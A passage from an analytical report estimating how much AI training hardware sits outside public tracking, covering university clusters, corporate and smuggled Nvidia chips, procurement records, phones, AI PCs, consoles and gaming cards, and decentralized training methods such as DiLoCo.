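| HiPerGator's B200s, Florida | 504 | 1,260 | 1.2% | 186 |
| Kempner cluster, Harvard | 1,144 | 950 | 0.9% | 246 |
| Vista, UT Austin | 600 | 600 | 0.6% | 390 |
| Center for Generative AI's Blackwell system, UT Austin | 72 | 180 | 0.2% | 1,300 |

(The last two columns assume FP16, and the last also assumes 50 percent utilization and a single run that has the whole machine. Vista is the system TACC opened in 2024 as a bridge to Horizon.)

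All of these clusters are far below the revoked executive order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at FP16 speeds. Horizon is a tenth of that size, or a fifth if FP8 speeds count. If the order were still in force, no American university would have to report any of these machines.

The training thresholds are much easier to reach. Horizon could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 230 days. HiPerGator, the Kempner cluster and Vista would each need at least six months to pass the EU threshold, but together they would need 83 days if they worked as efficiently as a single machine.

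In practice, hardly anyone gets a whole university cluster for that long, so a university's total hardware is a poor guide to what one research group can use. HiPerGator has nearly 7,000 users, or about 14 for each B200. Stanzione reported that Vista had run 697,000 jobs by mid-May 2026, or roughly 1,000 a day since it opened.

### What the main public dataset covers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents the main public dataset of AI supercomputers. It defines an AI supercomputer as a system that is on one campus, has chips suited to large-scale AI training, and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system when it first became operational.

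To find such systems, the researchers searched Google for terms like "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, and ran separate searches for each country. The searches turned up more than 20,000 websites. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract about 2,500 possible systems from these sites, then checked them by hand.

They also used company announcements, benchmark results and the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The Top500 often gives the total number of processing cores in a machine's accelerators, and dividing that by the number of cores in each chip gives the number of chips. The full dataset has 825 entries, of which 470 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, planned systems, doubtful reports and machines that were too small.

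Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compared its totals with estimates of chip production and of large companies' holdings. The dataset includes 20 to 37 percent of the H100s made before 2025 but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, and 43 percent of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's. Most of the missing capacity is probably in large corporate data centers, since governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

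In the dataset, the public sector's share of performance fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. (The rest has mixed ownership.) The performance of the leading public machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, compared with 2.7 for the leading corporate ones. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the share of large-scale machine learning models produced by academic institutions also fell, from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023.

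The 15 percent covers governments and universities together, and amounted to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, accounted for about a quarter of that, and universities owned only part of the rest. Better coverage would raise the 180,000 figure, but probably by less than it would raise the companies' total.

The dataset also becomes less useful for small clusters each year, because the minimum size rises with the leading machine. The minimum is one percent of the leader's capacity, which was about 35 H100-equivalents in early 2019, 150 in mid-2023 and 2,000 in March 2025. Harvard's cluster had about 430 in late 2023 and was easily large enough then. It would be too small to qualify as a new system in 2026, even after an expansion that more than doubled its speed. HiPerGator's new GPUs would have missed the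 cutoff too, although the University of Florida calls the machine the country's fastest university-owned supercomputer.

The rising cutoff makes sense for a study of leading AI machines, but it also means that a cluster of 1,000 H100s can drop out of the best public dataset without shrinking. Such a cluster could still train a model using 10^24 FLOP in under a month.

### What small companies hold

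Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That leaves 29 percent for all other owners, which is an upper limit on the share held by small companies. The 71 percent includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves and that few others own, so ownership of Nvidia's chips is a better guide to what smaller buyers hold.

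Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes around 60 percent of Nvidia's total to the same five companies and at least 3 percent to xAI. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and Chinese customers had bought about 400,000 through official channels. That leaves roughly a quarter of the total, or about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, which is a third of the estimated computing power in the world's gaming cards.

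Epoch AI knows of no comprehensive breakdown of this remainder, but describes its owners as a mix of smaller cloud providers, government-backed projects, companies that buy their own chips, and scientific bodies such as the US national laboratories. Some have large fleets, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, may own most of the remainder, but this is hard to confirm. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to chips, those 15 own less than 850,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of the remainder. For neoclouds to own more than half, even smaller providers or providers in other regions would have to own about as much again.

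Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that these chips didn't come from sales to the largest named customers, so they would make up between a tenth and half of the remaining quarter. Excluding these chips and those held by neoclouds, ordinary companies that own a few servers could easily have under 1 million H100-equivalents in total.

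This remainder may be growing. Nvidia said that its five largest customers made up slightly over half of its data-center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, and that its other customers led the quarter's growth. Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at over 55 percent for most of the previous year.

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out two kinds of hardware that small companies often use. The first is the ordinary plug-in graphics board. Engineers' workstations, rendering farms, visual-effects studios and internet cafés mostly use these, and the separate estimate of 200 million desktop cards already includes them. Counting these businesses separately would show how many cards share an owner, but it wouldn't add to the total.

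The other is older data-center hardware that its first owners have sold. Epoch AI's ownership data starts in 2022 and relies on sales by the chip designers, so it doesn't show who buys a chip secondhand. These chips are slow by current standards. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit had 27,648 V100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of the late 2010s, and Pilz and colleagues rate the whole machine at about 3,500 H100s. At that rate, even 100,000 resold V100s would be equivalent to only about 12,700 H100s. Resold A100s matter more because each is equivalent to almost a third of an H100.

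Most small businesses would fall below the draft treaty's proposed reporting threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. An internet café with 100 PCs, each with an RTX 4060, has about 3 H100-equivalents and would need over 500 such PCs to reach the threshold. A studio could reach it with about 75 RTX 5090s. A company with a single new AI server might exceed it, since eight B200s are equivalent to 20 H100s.

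Firms that specialize in AI can own much more. Tom's Hardware's *Exacluster with 144 Nvidia H200 AI GPUs detailed by its designer* describes one cluster that is nine times the proposed threshold and 0.14 percent of the threshold in the executive order.

### What makes a holding visible

University clusters are visible mostly because universities want people to know about them. The University of Florida unveiled HiPerGator before more than 125 guests. The cluster's user page lists the number of GPUs of each type and the memory per GPU, because researchers need those details to plan their work. When the Kempner Institute expanded its cluster, it announced how many chips of each type it was adding.

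Public spending records also show some of what universities hold. The National Science Foundation funds Horizon and publishes its awards. Public universities in many countries have to advertise large purchases, and their tenders can include chip models and quantities.

The Top500 list can reveal fairly small machines. Harvard's cluster ranked 85th in November 2024 with the equivalent of about 430 H100s, so the list extends well below that size. But participation is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues note that Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022. Submitting a machine also takes up valuable machine time, because the owner has to run the LINPACK benchmark.

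LINPACK is a poor test for AI hardware because it uses 64-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Eagle is about 1.3 times as fast on LINPACK but nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. A cluster of gaming cards would score particularly badly because Nvidia gives those cards very little 64-bit speed. It could be useful for training and still rank far too low to make the TOP500 list.

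The hardware that individual laboratories own is much harder to see. A professor who buys one eight-GPU server with grant money has no reason to announce it, and the grant record may list it only as "computing equipment". The purchase will appear in the university's accounts, but an outsider would have to know where to look. Florida's funding model reduces this problem somewhat. Faculty members have to invest in HiPerGator to use it, so money that might have paid for separate servers goes into one documented machine.

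Private donations also bypass grant databases. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave $500 million to found Harvard's Kempner Institute. The public could still learn about its hardware, in part because a student newspaper reported the purchase of its H100s a month later (Martinez and Mezitis, 2023, *Harvard’s Kempner Institute Expands Academic Computing Cluster, Adds Nearly 400 GPUs*). A donor and a university could probably keep such a purchase quiet if they wanted to.

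Even well-documented machines can be hard to trace after their owners replace them. In March 2025, the University of Florida (2025) listed 1,120 A100s and 560 GeForce RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards in HiPerGator, and planned to replace most of the system that year. The A100s had about as much computing power as 350 H100s. When it announced the new machine, the university confirmed that it had replaced them but didn't say where they went. They may be in storage, in another department or with a new owner.

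Small companies have fewer reasons to publish anything. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 but disclosed that count only in March 2025, when it filed to go public. Epoch AI infers from the fleet's 10 megawatts of power capacity that it was a mix of A100s, RTX cards and other lower-power chips. The fleet would have had the computing power of at most 5,400 H100s, and probably much less. A company with a similar fleet that stayed private would not have to make that disclosure.

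### What Chinese procurement records reveal

China offers the best test of how much purchasing records can reveal, because US export controls give buyers there a reason to be discreet. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses public records to investigate security threats, reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

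C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total for the purchases, made between July 1 and January 15, at 11,942,350 renminbi (about $1.7 million), or about $30,000 per chip. The chips would fill seven eight-GPU servers, and even if all of them were B200s, they would have only as much computing power as 140 H100s. C4ADS found the purchases inside multimillion-dollar contracts that covered many products and vendors, which makes a single chip purchase hard to spot. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry.

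The study shows that investigators can find very small holdings in public documents, sometimes even when the buyer has a reason to hide them. It provides much less evidence of how many chips Chinese universities own, because it covers only six and a half months and C4ADS counted only chips that the available documents named. The count would miss a contract for "one AI server" with no chip model, a purchase through a private company, or computing power that a university rented from a cloud provider. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

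The Wire China identified at least 23 Chinese partners of Nvidia that had won bids since 2022 to supply organizations on a US trade blacklist. Product names were missing from some records, so they didn't show whether every deal included Nvidia products.

Other searches have found more, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which records investigators examine. In earlier work with the New York Times, C4ADS searched over 100,000 procurement documents. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices openly named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels. WireScreen also found that Tsinghua University had awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card, so tenders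 can also reveal some of the consumer GPUs that institutions buy.

Even if all 56 chips in the C4ADS count were B200s, they would be less than 0.05 percent of Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled computing power, which is 300,000 H100-equivalents. The two numbers cover different periods and buyers, and Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips went through server makers or small Asian cloud companies. Still, the gap is so large that scaling up the C4ADS count would be a very unreliable way to estimate the total.

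### Why one fleet is worth more than the same speed in scattered PCs

A fleet in one building is more useful for a training run than gaming PCs with the same combined speed. One of HiPerGator's eight-GPU servers has about the same rated speed as 320 RTX 5070s. An organizer would need permission from one administrator to use it, instead of from 320 households. All 63 servers are the same model, so software that works on one should work on the rest, whereas home PCs have many combinations of cards, drivers and operating systems.

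The server also has more memory in one place. Each B200 has 180 GB, for a total of 1,440 GB. The 320 gaming cards have 3,840 GB in total, but only 12 GB each. A model with 10 billion parameters, about the size of INTELLECT-1, needs 20 GB just to store its parameters in 16-bit precision, which fits on one B200 but not on one RTX 5070.

Institutional networks are also much faster. Each of Horizon's GPU nodes has an 800 Gbit/s link, which can carry those 20 GB in 0.2 seconds. Connections between campuses are also fast. The University of Florida (2026) reports that its regional research network has had a 400 Gbit/s path to Internet2, the US research backbone, since February 2022. The same transfer would take 0.4 seconds if it had that path to itself, compared with over two hours on a home connection that uploads at 20 Mbit/s. A run across several campuses would therefore depend far less on low-communication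 training than one across home PCs.

A server room runs day and night, unlike a gaming PC, so it draws power more steadily. It also does more computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 needs about 2,080 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so HiPerGator's 504 B200s need about 1 megawatt. Matching their speed would take about 20,000 RTX 5070s, which would draw up to 5 megawatts, not counting the rest of each PC.

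With these advantages, relatively few small fleets are enough for a large run. About 130 eight-GPU B200 servers have the same rated speed as 2,600 H100s, which could reach the EU threshold in 90 days. A few dozen companies and university departments could together own that many servers.

Such a run would still be hard to hide at a university. Job schedulers there normally record who used which machines and for how long, and a run that occupied most of a cluster for months would leave thousands of researchers waiting. A small company that owns its servers has no outside users to notice the run, and it may never share its logs with anyone else.

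## Do phones, laptops, AI PCs and consoles add training capacity?

Almost none of the computing power in phones and new laptops is useful for training a large model, even though the world's phones have about as much theoretical computing power as its gaming cards and new laptops could soon add a similar amount. The chips are designed to run finished models, each device has too little memory, and the software rarely allows training. The main exceptions are a few PCs with very large memory, which can hold models far too big for a gaming card but aren't especially fast.

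### The case for counting them

One argument for counting these devices is that there are so many of them. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) counts more than 6.5 billion smartphones and proposes training on them while they're idle, much as SETI@home used idle home computers to search radio signals. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) puts the average idle time at eight hours a day. Many of these devices also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a small part of the main chip built to run trained models. Apple has put one in every iPhone chip since 2017.

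In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate that phones shipped from 2020 to 2024 have a total computing power of 9,278 exaFLOP/s, or about 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. For each year, they multiply each manufacturer's shipments by the average speed of its phones' chips, then add up the results.

| Year | Phones shipped (millions) | Total exaFLOP/s | Implied average per phone (TFLOP/s) |
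| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1,265 | 817 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 1,350 | 1,637 | 1.21 |
| 2022 | 1,193 | 1,788 | 1.50 |
| 2023 | 1,142 | 2,278 | 1.99 |
| 2024 | 1,223 | 2,758 | 2.26 |
| Total | 6,173 | 9,278 | 1.50 |

The yearly totals add up correctly, but they don't match the averages in the text. Shen and colleagues give an average of 1.38 TFLOP/s for 2024, which would make that year's total 1,688 exaFLOP/s instead of 2,758.

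The larger problem is the speed assigned to each brand. The estimate uses about 3.4 TFLOP/s for every Samsung phone shipped in 2024, as if Samsung sold only its fastest models, and even higher figures for Xiaomi and OPPO. If phones from these three brands were only as fast as those in the "others" group, the 2024 total would fall by more than half. The estimate also assumes that every phone shipped since 2020 still works.

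Taken at face value, 9,278 exaFLOP/s equals 9.4 million H100s, close to the central estimate of 10.6 million for gaming cards. Shen and colleagues conclude that about 30 recent iPhones match one H100, but they use the H100's 32-bit speed, 59.3 TFLOP/s. Training normally uses 16-bit arithmetic, which the H100 runs nearly 17 times as fast. By that measure, matching one H100 takes almost 500 iPhones, or perhaps 250 if the phones also run twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

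In *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*, the economist DeLong (2026) guesses more loosely that the world's computing power is about 10^22 8-bit operations per second, mostly in personal devices, with about 4 percent in data centers and other intensively used systems. But an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second, so his total equals only 5 million H100s, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips running at the end of 2025. DeLong is right that most personal devices sit idle, but his numbers don't show that they hold most of the world's computing power.

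### What a TOPS figure measures

Manufacturers rate NPUs in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, and usually count operations on 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. A trained model often works well with its parameters rounded to that precision. But training makes many tiny adjustments to the parameters, and such coarse rounding would erase most of them. Even training runs that use 8-bit floating-point numbers keep some values at higher precision.

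Two papers report how much speed remains at 16 bits. In *Striking the Balance*, Taka, Roesti and colleagues (2025) wrote optimized matrix multiplication programs for two generations of AMD's laptop NPU and timed them on mini PCs. Four of the six authors worked at AMD, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. In *Orion*, Kumaresan (2026) reports a similar measurement for Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end Macs.

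| NPU | Advertised TOPS | Measured 8-bit TOPS | Measured 16-bit TFLOP/s | NPUs per H100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD XDNA | 10 | 6.76 | 3.14 | 315 |
| AMD XDNA2 | 50 | 38.05 | 14.71 | 67 |
| Apple M4 Max | 38 | – | 19 | 52 |

(The last column divides the H100's rated 989 TFLOP/s by the measured 16-bit speed.)

Apple's unit converts 8-bit numbers to 16-bit before multiplying them, so 8-bit numbers reduce memory traffic but don't speed up the arithmetic. AMD's newer NPU runs faster at 8 bits, and its 16-bit speed is only 29 percent of the advertised figure.

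A laptop with AMD's 50-TOPS NPU makes a good worked example, since Microsoft requires at least 40 TOPS for its "Copilot+ PC" label:

- Dividing the H100's 989 TFLOP/s by the advertised 50 TOPS suggests that 20 laptops match one H100.
- Using the measured 16-bit speed of 14.71 TFLOP/s raises that to 67 laptops.
- At 50 percent utilization, each laptop would deliver 7.4 TFLOP/s. The ratio would still be 67 if the H100 also ran at 50 percent.
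- In the training experiment described below, Apple's NPU obtained only about 2.2 percent of its measured peak. At that rate the laptop would deliver 0.32 TFLOP/s, and matching an H100 at 50 percent utilization would take about 1,500 laptops.

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take 175,000 of these laptops in the optimistic case and 4 million in the pessimistic one. Both figures assume that the laptops run day and night, lose no time to communication and can fit the work in memory.

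AI PCs could still, in theory, add a large amount of computing power. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y*, counts 75.5 million PC graphics processors shipped in the second quarter of 2026, or 120 for every 100 PCs, which implies about 63 million PCs. If every one had this NPU, a single quarter's shipments would hold 0.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with about 0.7 million for a quarter's gaming cards. Many new PCs have a slower NPU or none, so the 0.9 million figure is an upper limit.

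### Why training is harder than running a model

Running a model takes only a forward pass, which sends data through the network to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer then applies the changes, using extra values stored for every parameter.

Memory is the first obstacle. Xue and colleagues estimate that a phone app can typically use at most 512 MB, even on a phone advertised with 8 to 12 GB, and that a laptop often has 10 GB or less to spare. At their figure of 16 bytes per parameter, a phone could hold the training state of a model with up to 32 million parameters, and a laptop could hold that of a model with up to 625 million. Training also has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass for the backward pass, which would reduce both numbers.

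Some NPUs also treat a model's parameters as fixed. Software for Apple's NPU, for example, builds them into the compiled program. This works well for an app that runs the same model thousands of times, but training changes the parameters at every step. In Kumaresan's first version, recompiling took 4.2 seconds per step, while the computation itself took 0.9 seconds.

The unit's arithmetic also hinders training. *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a study that reverse-engineered the same unit, found that it multiplies only in FP16, although it adds the products more precisely. FP16 cannot represent numbers larger than 65,504. An earlier attempt to train on the unit failed at the second step after a restart, partly because values had exceeded that limit.

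Slow memory can keep a fast NPU from reaching its peak speed. The M1's NPU can perform about 12 TFLOP/s but reads only 85 GB of data per second from main memory, so it reaches that speed only when it performs about 141 operations per byte read. Xue and colleagues put the large matrix multiplications in training at 100 to 200 operations per byte, which is around that threshold. The optimizer performs only one or two per byte, which would limit the NPU to about 1 percent of its peak speed.

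Heat and batteries limit how long a device can run at full speed. Based on Bryngelson's energy measurements, the M1's NPU would draw about 6 watts at full speed, not counting the rest of the device. A typical phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours and would last two and a half hours at that rate. A phone could train while charging, but it has no fan, so it would probably have to slow down to avoid overheating.

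Software may be the hardest barrier for an outside organizer to remove. Apple's supported route to its NPU is Core ML, a framework for running models. An app can request the NPU, but Core ML assigns each part of the work to a processor and, according to Kumaresan, doesn't support training. Bryngelson reached the NPU directly through private interfaces, which operating system updates can break.

*TileFuse* (2026), a library for running language models on AMD's NPUs, describes AMD's tools as open source and other vendors' software as more closed. But *IRONSmith* (2026) notes that programming these NPUs still takes deep expertise, because the programmer has to specify how data move between the chip's many small processors.

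### What happened when people tried

Kumaresan trained a model with 110 million parameters on the NPU of one Mac Studio desktop with an M4 Max chip. The improved version avoids recompiling at every step by unloading each program, rewriting its parameter files on disk and loading it again, which takes 0.49 seconds instead of 4.2. The CPU still runs the optimizer and part of the backward pass.

The run completed 1,000 steps in 22.4 minutes without numerical errors. Kumaresan reports a speed of 0.656 TFLOP/s, which counts only the time spent computing. With reloading time included, the speed was about 0.41 TFLOP/s, or 2.2 percent of the NPU's measured peak. An H100 at 50 percent utilization could do the whole run's arithmetic in just over a second.

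The experiment shows that the NPU can train a small language model, but it doesn't show that the resulting model was good. Kumaresan calls the training mechanically stable and says a useful model would need thousands of steps. The faster version also learned less than the slower one. After 1,000 steps, its loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen from 12.3 to about 9, compared with 6.2 for the slower version. Kumaresan attributes the gap to a different order of training examples. The gap seems large for data order alone to explain, and a repeat run with identical data would settle the question.

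There is less evidence for AMD's NPUs. Taka and colleagues describe earlier work that fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the first-generation NPU. Moving the matrix multiplications to the NPU made fine-tuning 2.8 times as fast as using the CPU alone. That speedup helps someone adapting a small model on one laptop, but a discrete graphics card would be a more demanding comparison than a CPU.

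Phones already do some training. Since 2017, Google has used federated learning to improve word predictions in its phone keyboard. Each phone trains a copy of a small model on its owner's typing and sends back only the changes to the model. Shen and colleagues note that this approach normally requires each device to hold the complete model, which rules out anything close to a frontier model. They call training large language models on small devices an open problem.

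Xue and colleagues propose a system called CLEAVE to get around this. A central server keeps the model and the optimizer's values and splits each matrix multiplication into small pieces. Each device receives some rows and columns, multiplies them and returns a small block of the result. Because the inputs are larger than the results, most of the traffic goes over the download link, which is usually faster than the upload link. If a device disconnects, the server sends its piece to another device.

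The CLEAVE paper reports tests with models of up to 70 billion parameters and scaling to 8,192 devices. At its assumed speeds of 5 TFLOP/s for a phone and 27 for a fast laptop, 8,192 phones would match the theoretical throughput of 41 H100s, and the same number of laptops would match 224. The paper also reports per-batch times comparable to cloud training, but the device failures were simulated, and no public training run has used thousands of phones this way.

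At least one of their tables also needs correcting. It gives 3.9 seconds for a phone to run the forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or word pieces. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 13 × 10^9 × 128 × 1,024 ≈ 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP.

At 5 TFLOP/s that takes 11 minutes, about 175 times as long. The published time is roughly right for a single sequence. The same error affects the laptop and data-center times, so it doesn't change how the devices compare, but it makes training on any of them look much faster than it would be.

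### PCs with large unified memory

In some new PCs, the CPU and GPU share one large pool of memory, called unified memory. In June 2026, Nvidia announced the RTX Spark, a chip for Windows laptops and small desktops with up to 128 GB of unified memory (Nvidia, 2026). The first machines were due to go on sale that autumn. Nvidia advertises 1 petaflop (1,000 TFLOP/s) of AI performance and says the chip can run language models with 120 billion parameters.

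Nvidia's petaflop figure for the RTX Spark is about equal to an H100's 16-bit speed, but it may count 4-bit operations and skipped zeros, as the RTX 5070's advertised speed does. The announcement doesn't explain how Nvidia counted, but the chip has 4-bit matrix units and the same number of cores as the RTX 5070 (6,144), and the two advertised speeds are nearly identical. If Nvidia counted both the same way, the RTX Spark's 16-bit training speed is about 62 TFLOP/s, or a sixteenth of an H100's. It could be twice that if Nvidia left out a restriction that halves 16-bit training speed on gaming cards. The chip may run slower than either figure in thin laptops.

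The main advance is in memory capacity. At 16 bytes per parameter, 128 GB can hold the training state of a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 750 million for the RTX 5070's 12 GB. Training the larger model from scratch on one machine would still take four to eight years at 50 percent utilization. This assumes 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, which works out to about 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Fine-tuning an existing model is a much more realistic use.

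Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop for AI developers that went on sale in October 2025, has the same amount of memory and advertised speed. Its 200 Gbit/s network port lets an owner link two of them without relying on a home network. Two or three of these machines in one room could work together much more easily than scattered gaming PCs.

Some Macs have even more memory. In 2025 Apple sold a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of unified memory, enough to hold the training state of a 32-billion-parameter model. Apple's MLX framework supports training on the GPU, so training on a Mac doesn't require the NPU. Kumaresan notes that the M4 Max's GPU is also faster than its NPU at running language models.

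There is no good public count of any of these machines. Nvidia's announcement gives no sales forecast for the RTX Spark. Apple stopped reporting unit sales in 2018 and never broke down Mac sales by memory size. If Nvidia's partners sold a million RTX Sparks, the machines would hold about 63,000 to 126,000 H100-equivalents, around 1 percent of the estimated gaming stock. The estimate of desktop cards wouldn't include them, because their GPU isn't a plug-in board.

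### Consoles

Modern game consoles have capable graphics processors, but their owners can't freely use them for training. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox run software the manufacturer has approved, so the organizer of a training run would need Sony's or Microsoft's cooperation, or a way to break the protection on millions of machines. Either company could in principle distribute a training program to its customers, but then one large company would control the pool, and regulators would know which company to ask about it.

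The historical exception is the Condor Cluster, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory built in 2010 from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles. The Air Force wanted cheap computing power for tasks such as processing radar images, and Sony let owners install Linux on the console until it removed the option in a software update that same year. The cluster reached about 500 TFLOP/s, roughly half the rated speed of one H100, although the cluster's figure is for higher-precision arithmetic.

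### A verdict by type of device

Small devices can generate data for reinforcement learning more easily than they can train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The devices making the attempts only have to run the model, so they don't need memory for the optimizer or the backward pass. They do need regular copies of the updated model, and they have to produce text fast enough to be useful.

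A parameter stored in 4 bits takes half a byte, so 512 MB holds a model with at most about 1 billion parameters, 10 GB holds one with 20 billion, and 128 GB has ample room for 120 billion. Speed depends heavily on how fast the device reads memory, because producing one token usually means reading every parameter the model uses. The DGX Spark reads 273 GB per second, so a 120-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would produce fewer than five tokens per second for a single user. Models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token run much faster, and generating many texts at once also produces far more tokens per second in total.

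| Device | Training a large model | Generating data for reinforcement learning | Running models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones | Negligible | Very small models only | Good for small models |
| Ordinary laptops and AI PCs | Negligible today | Possible with small models, but slow | Good for small and some mid-sized models |
| RTX Spark and DGX Spark PCs | Minor, unless sales reach many millions | Useful | Good, including some large models |
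| High-memory Macs | Minor | Useful | Good, including some of the largest open models |
| Consoles | None without the manufacturer | None without the manufacturer | None without the manufacturer |

The conclusion about AI PCs is the most likely to change, because their NPUs already have some 16-bit speed and better software could bring training closer to the optimistic figure of 67 laptops per H100. Training on phones would require both new software and a change in how much memory apps can use. For now, an estimate of untracked training hardware can leave out phones, consoles and ordinary laptops' NPUs with little error. It should include large-memory PCs if sales figures become available.

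## Can a gaming card help train a large model?

A gaming card can help train a large model, but only as a small part of a group. More than half of gaming cards have too little memory to train a model with more than about half a billion parameters, while the largest model trained in the internet runs described below has 72 billion. Researchers have published ways around each obstacle to using gaming cards, but tested most of them on data-center chips. Every large internet run whose hardware is on record also used data-center chips.

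### What fits in a card's memory

Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, the figure used above for phones and laptops. In the common method, mixed-precision training, the chip multiplies in 16 bits and keeps 32-bit copies of the values that need more precision. For each parameter it stores:

- the parameter itself in 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error, in 16 bits (2 bytes)
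- a 32-bit master copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't erase small changes (4 bytes)
- two 32-bit running averages, which the usual optimizer, Adam, uses to decide how far to move the parameter (8 bytes)

Keeping everything in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes per parameter. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) count 12 bytes for each parameter and its Adam averages, and a 32-bit gradient adds 4 more.

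Dividing a card's memory by 16 bytes per parameter gives the size of the largest model it could train alone. The table applies this to the desktop cards in Valve's July 2026 list, using each card's standard memory size. Standard sizes are safer to use than Valve's own memory figures, which have had errors.

| Memory | Share of listed desktop cards | Share of their computing power | Largest model |
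| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GB or less | 52% | 25% | 0.5 billion parameters |
| 8 or 16 GB, depending on the version | 11% | 14% | 0.5 or 1 billion |
| 10 or 12 GB | 27% | 32% | 0.75 billion |
| 16 GB | 10% | 29% | 1 billion |
| 24 GB, such as the RTX 4090 | Too rare for the list | – | 1.5 billion |
| 32 GB, such as the RTX 5090 | Too rare for the list | – | 2 billion |

More than half of the cards have 8 GB of memory or less, but they account for only a quarter of the computing power. A project that accepted only cards with at least 10 GB would therefore lose a smaller share of the computing power than of the cards.

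The real limits are lower because the card also has to store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. It can discard most of them and recompute them when needed, but this takes roughly a third more computation.

Moving the master copy and Adam's averages to the PC's main memory also saves space, leaving 4 bytes per parameter on the card. A 12 GB card could then hold a model with 3 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. The PC would need 36 GB of free main memory and would spend time moving data to and from the card.

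### What fits through a home connection

In ordinary training on many chips, every chip has a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each step the chips average their gradients, so that all the copies stay identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what this would require of a home connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps). If synchronizing may take ten minutes, and the node has to both send its gradients and receive the average, the largest possible model has

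60 × 10^6 bits/s × 600 s ÷ 2 ÷ 32 bits ≈ 560 million parameters,

which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. A home connection thus sets about the same limit as the memory of an 8 to 12 GB card.

Ten minutes per step would also be far too slow, since a large run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take eight days per step and about 5,000 years for the whole run.

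DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, reduces this traffic by synchronizing less often:

1. Every node starts from the same parameters.
2. Each node trains alone on its own data for a number of steps, H.
3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The nodes average these differences and use the result to update the shared parameters. The update includes momentum, meaning that it carries over part of the previous updates.
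5. Every node continues from the new shared parameters.

The nodes send as much data per synchronization as before, but only once every H steps. According to Epoch AI, H can be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic by a factor of 500.

INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, synchronized its nodes every 100 training steps (H = 100). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each round took about 38 minutes of computing followed by 8.3 minutes of synchronizing, so the nodes spent 82 percent of their time computing.

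### Compressing the updates

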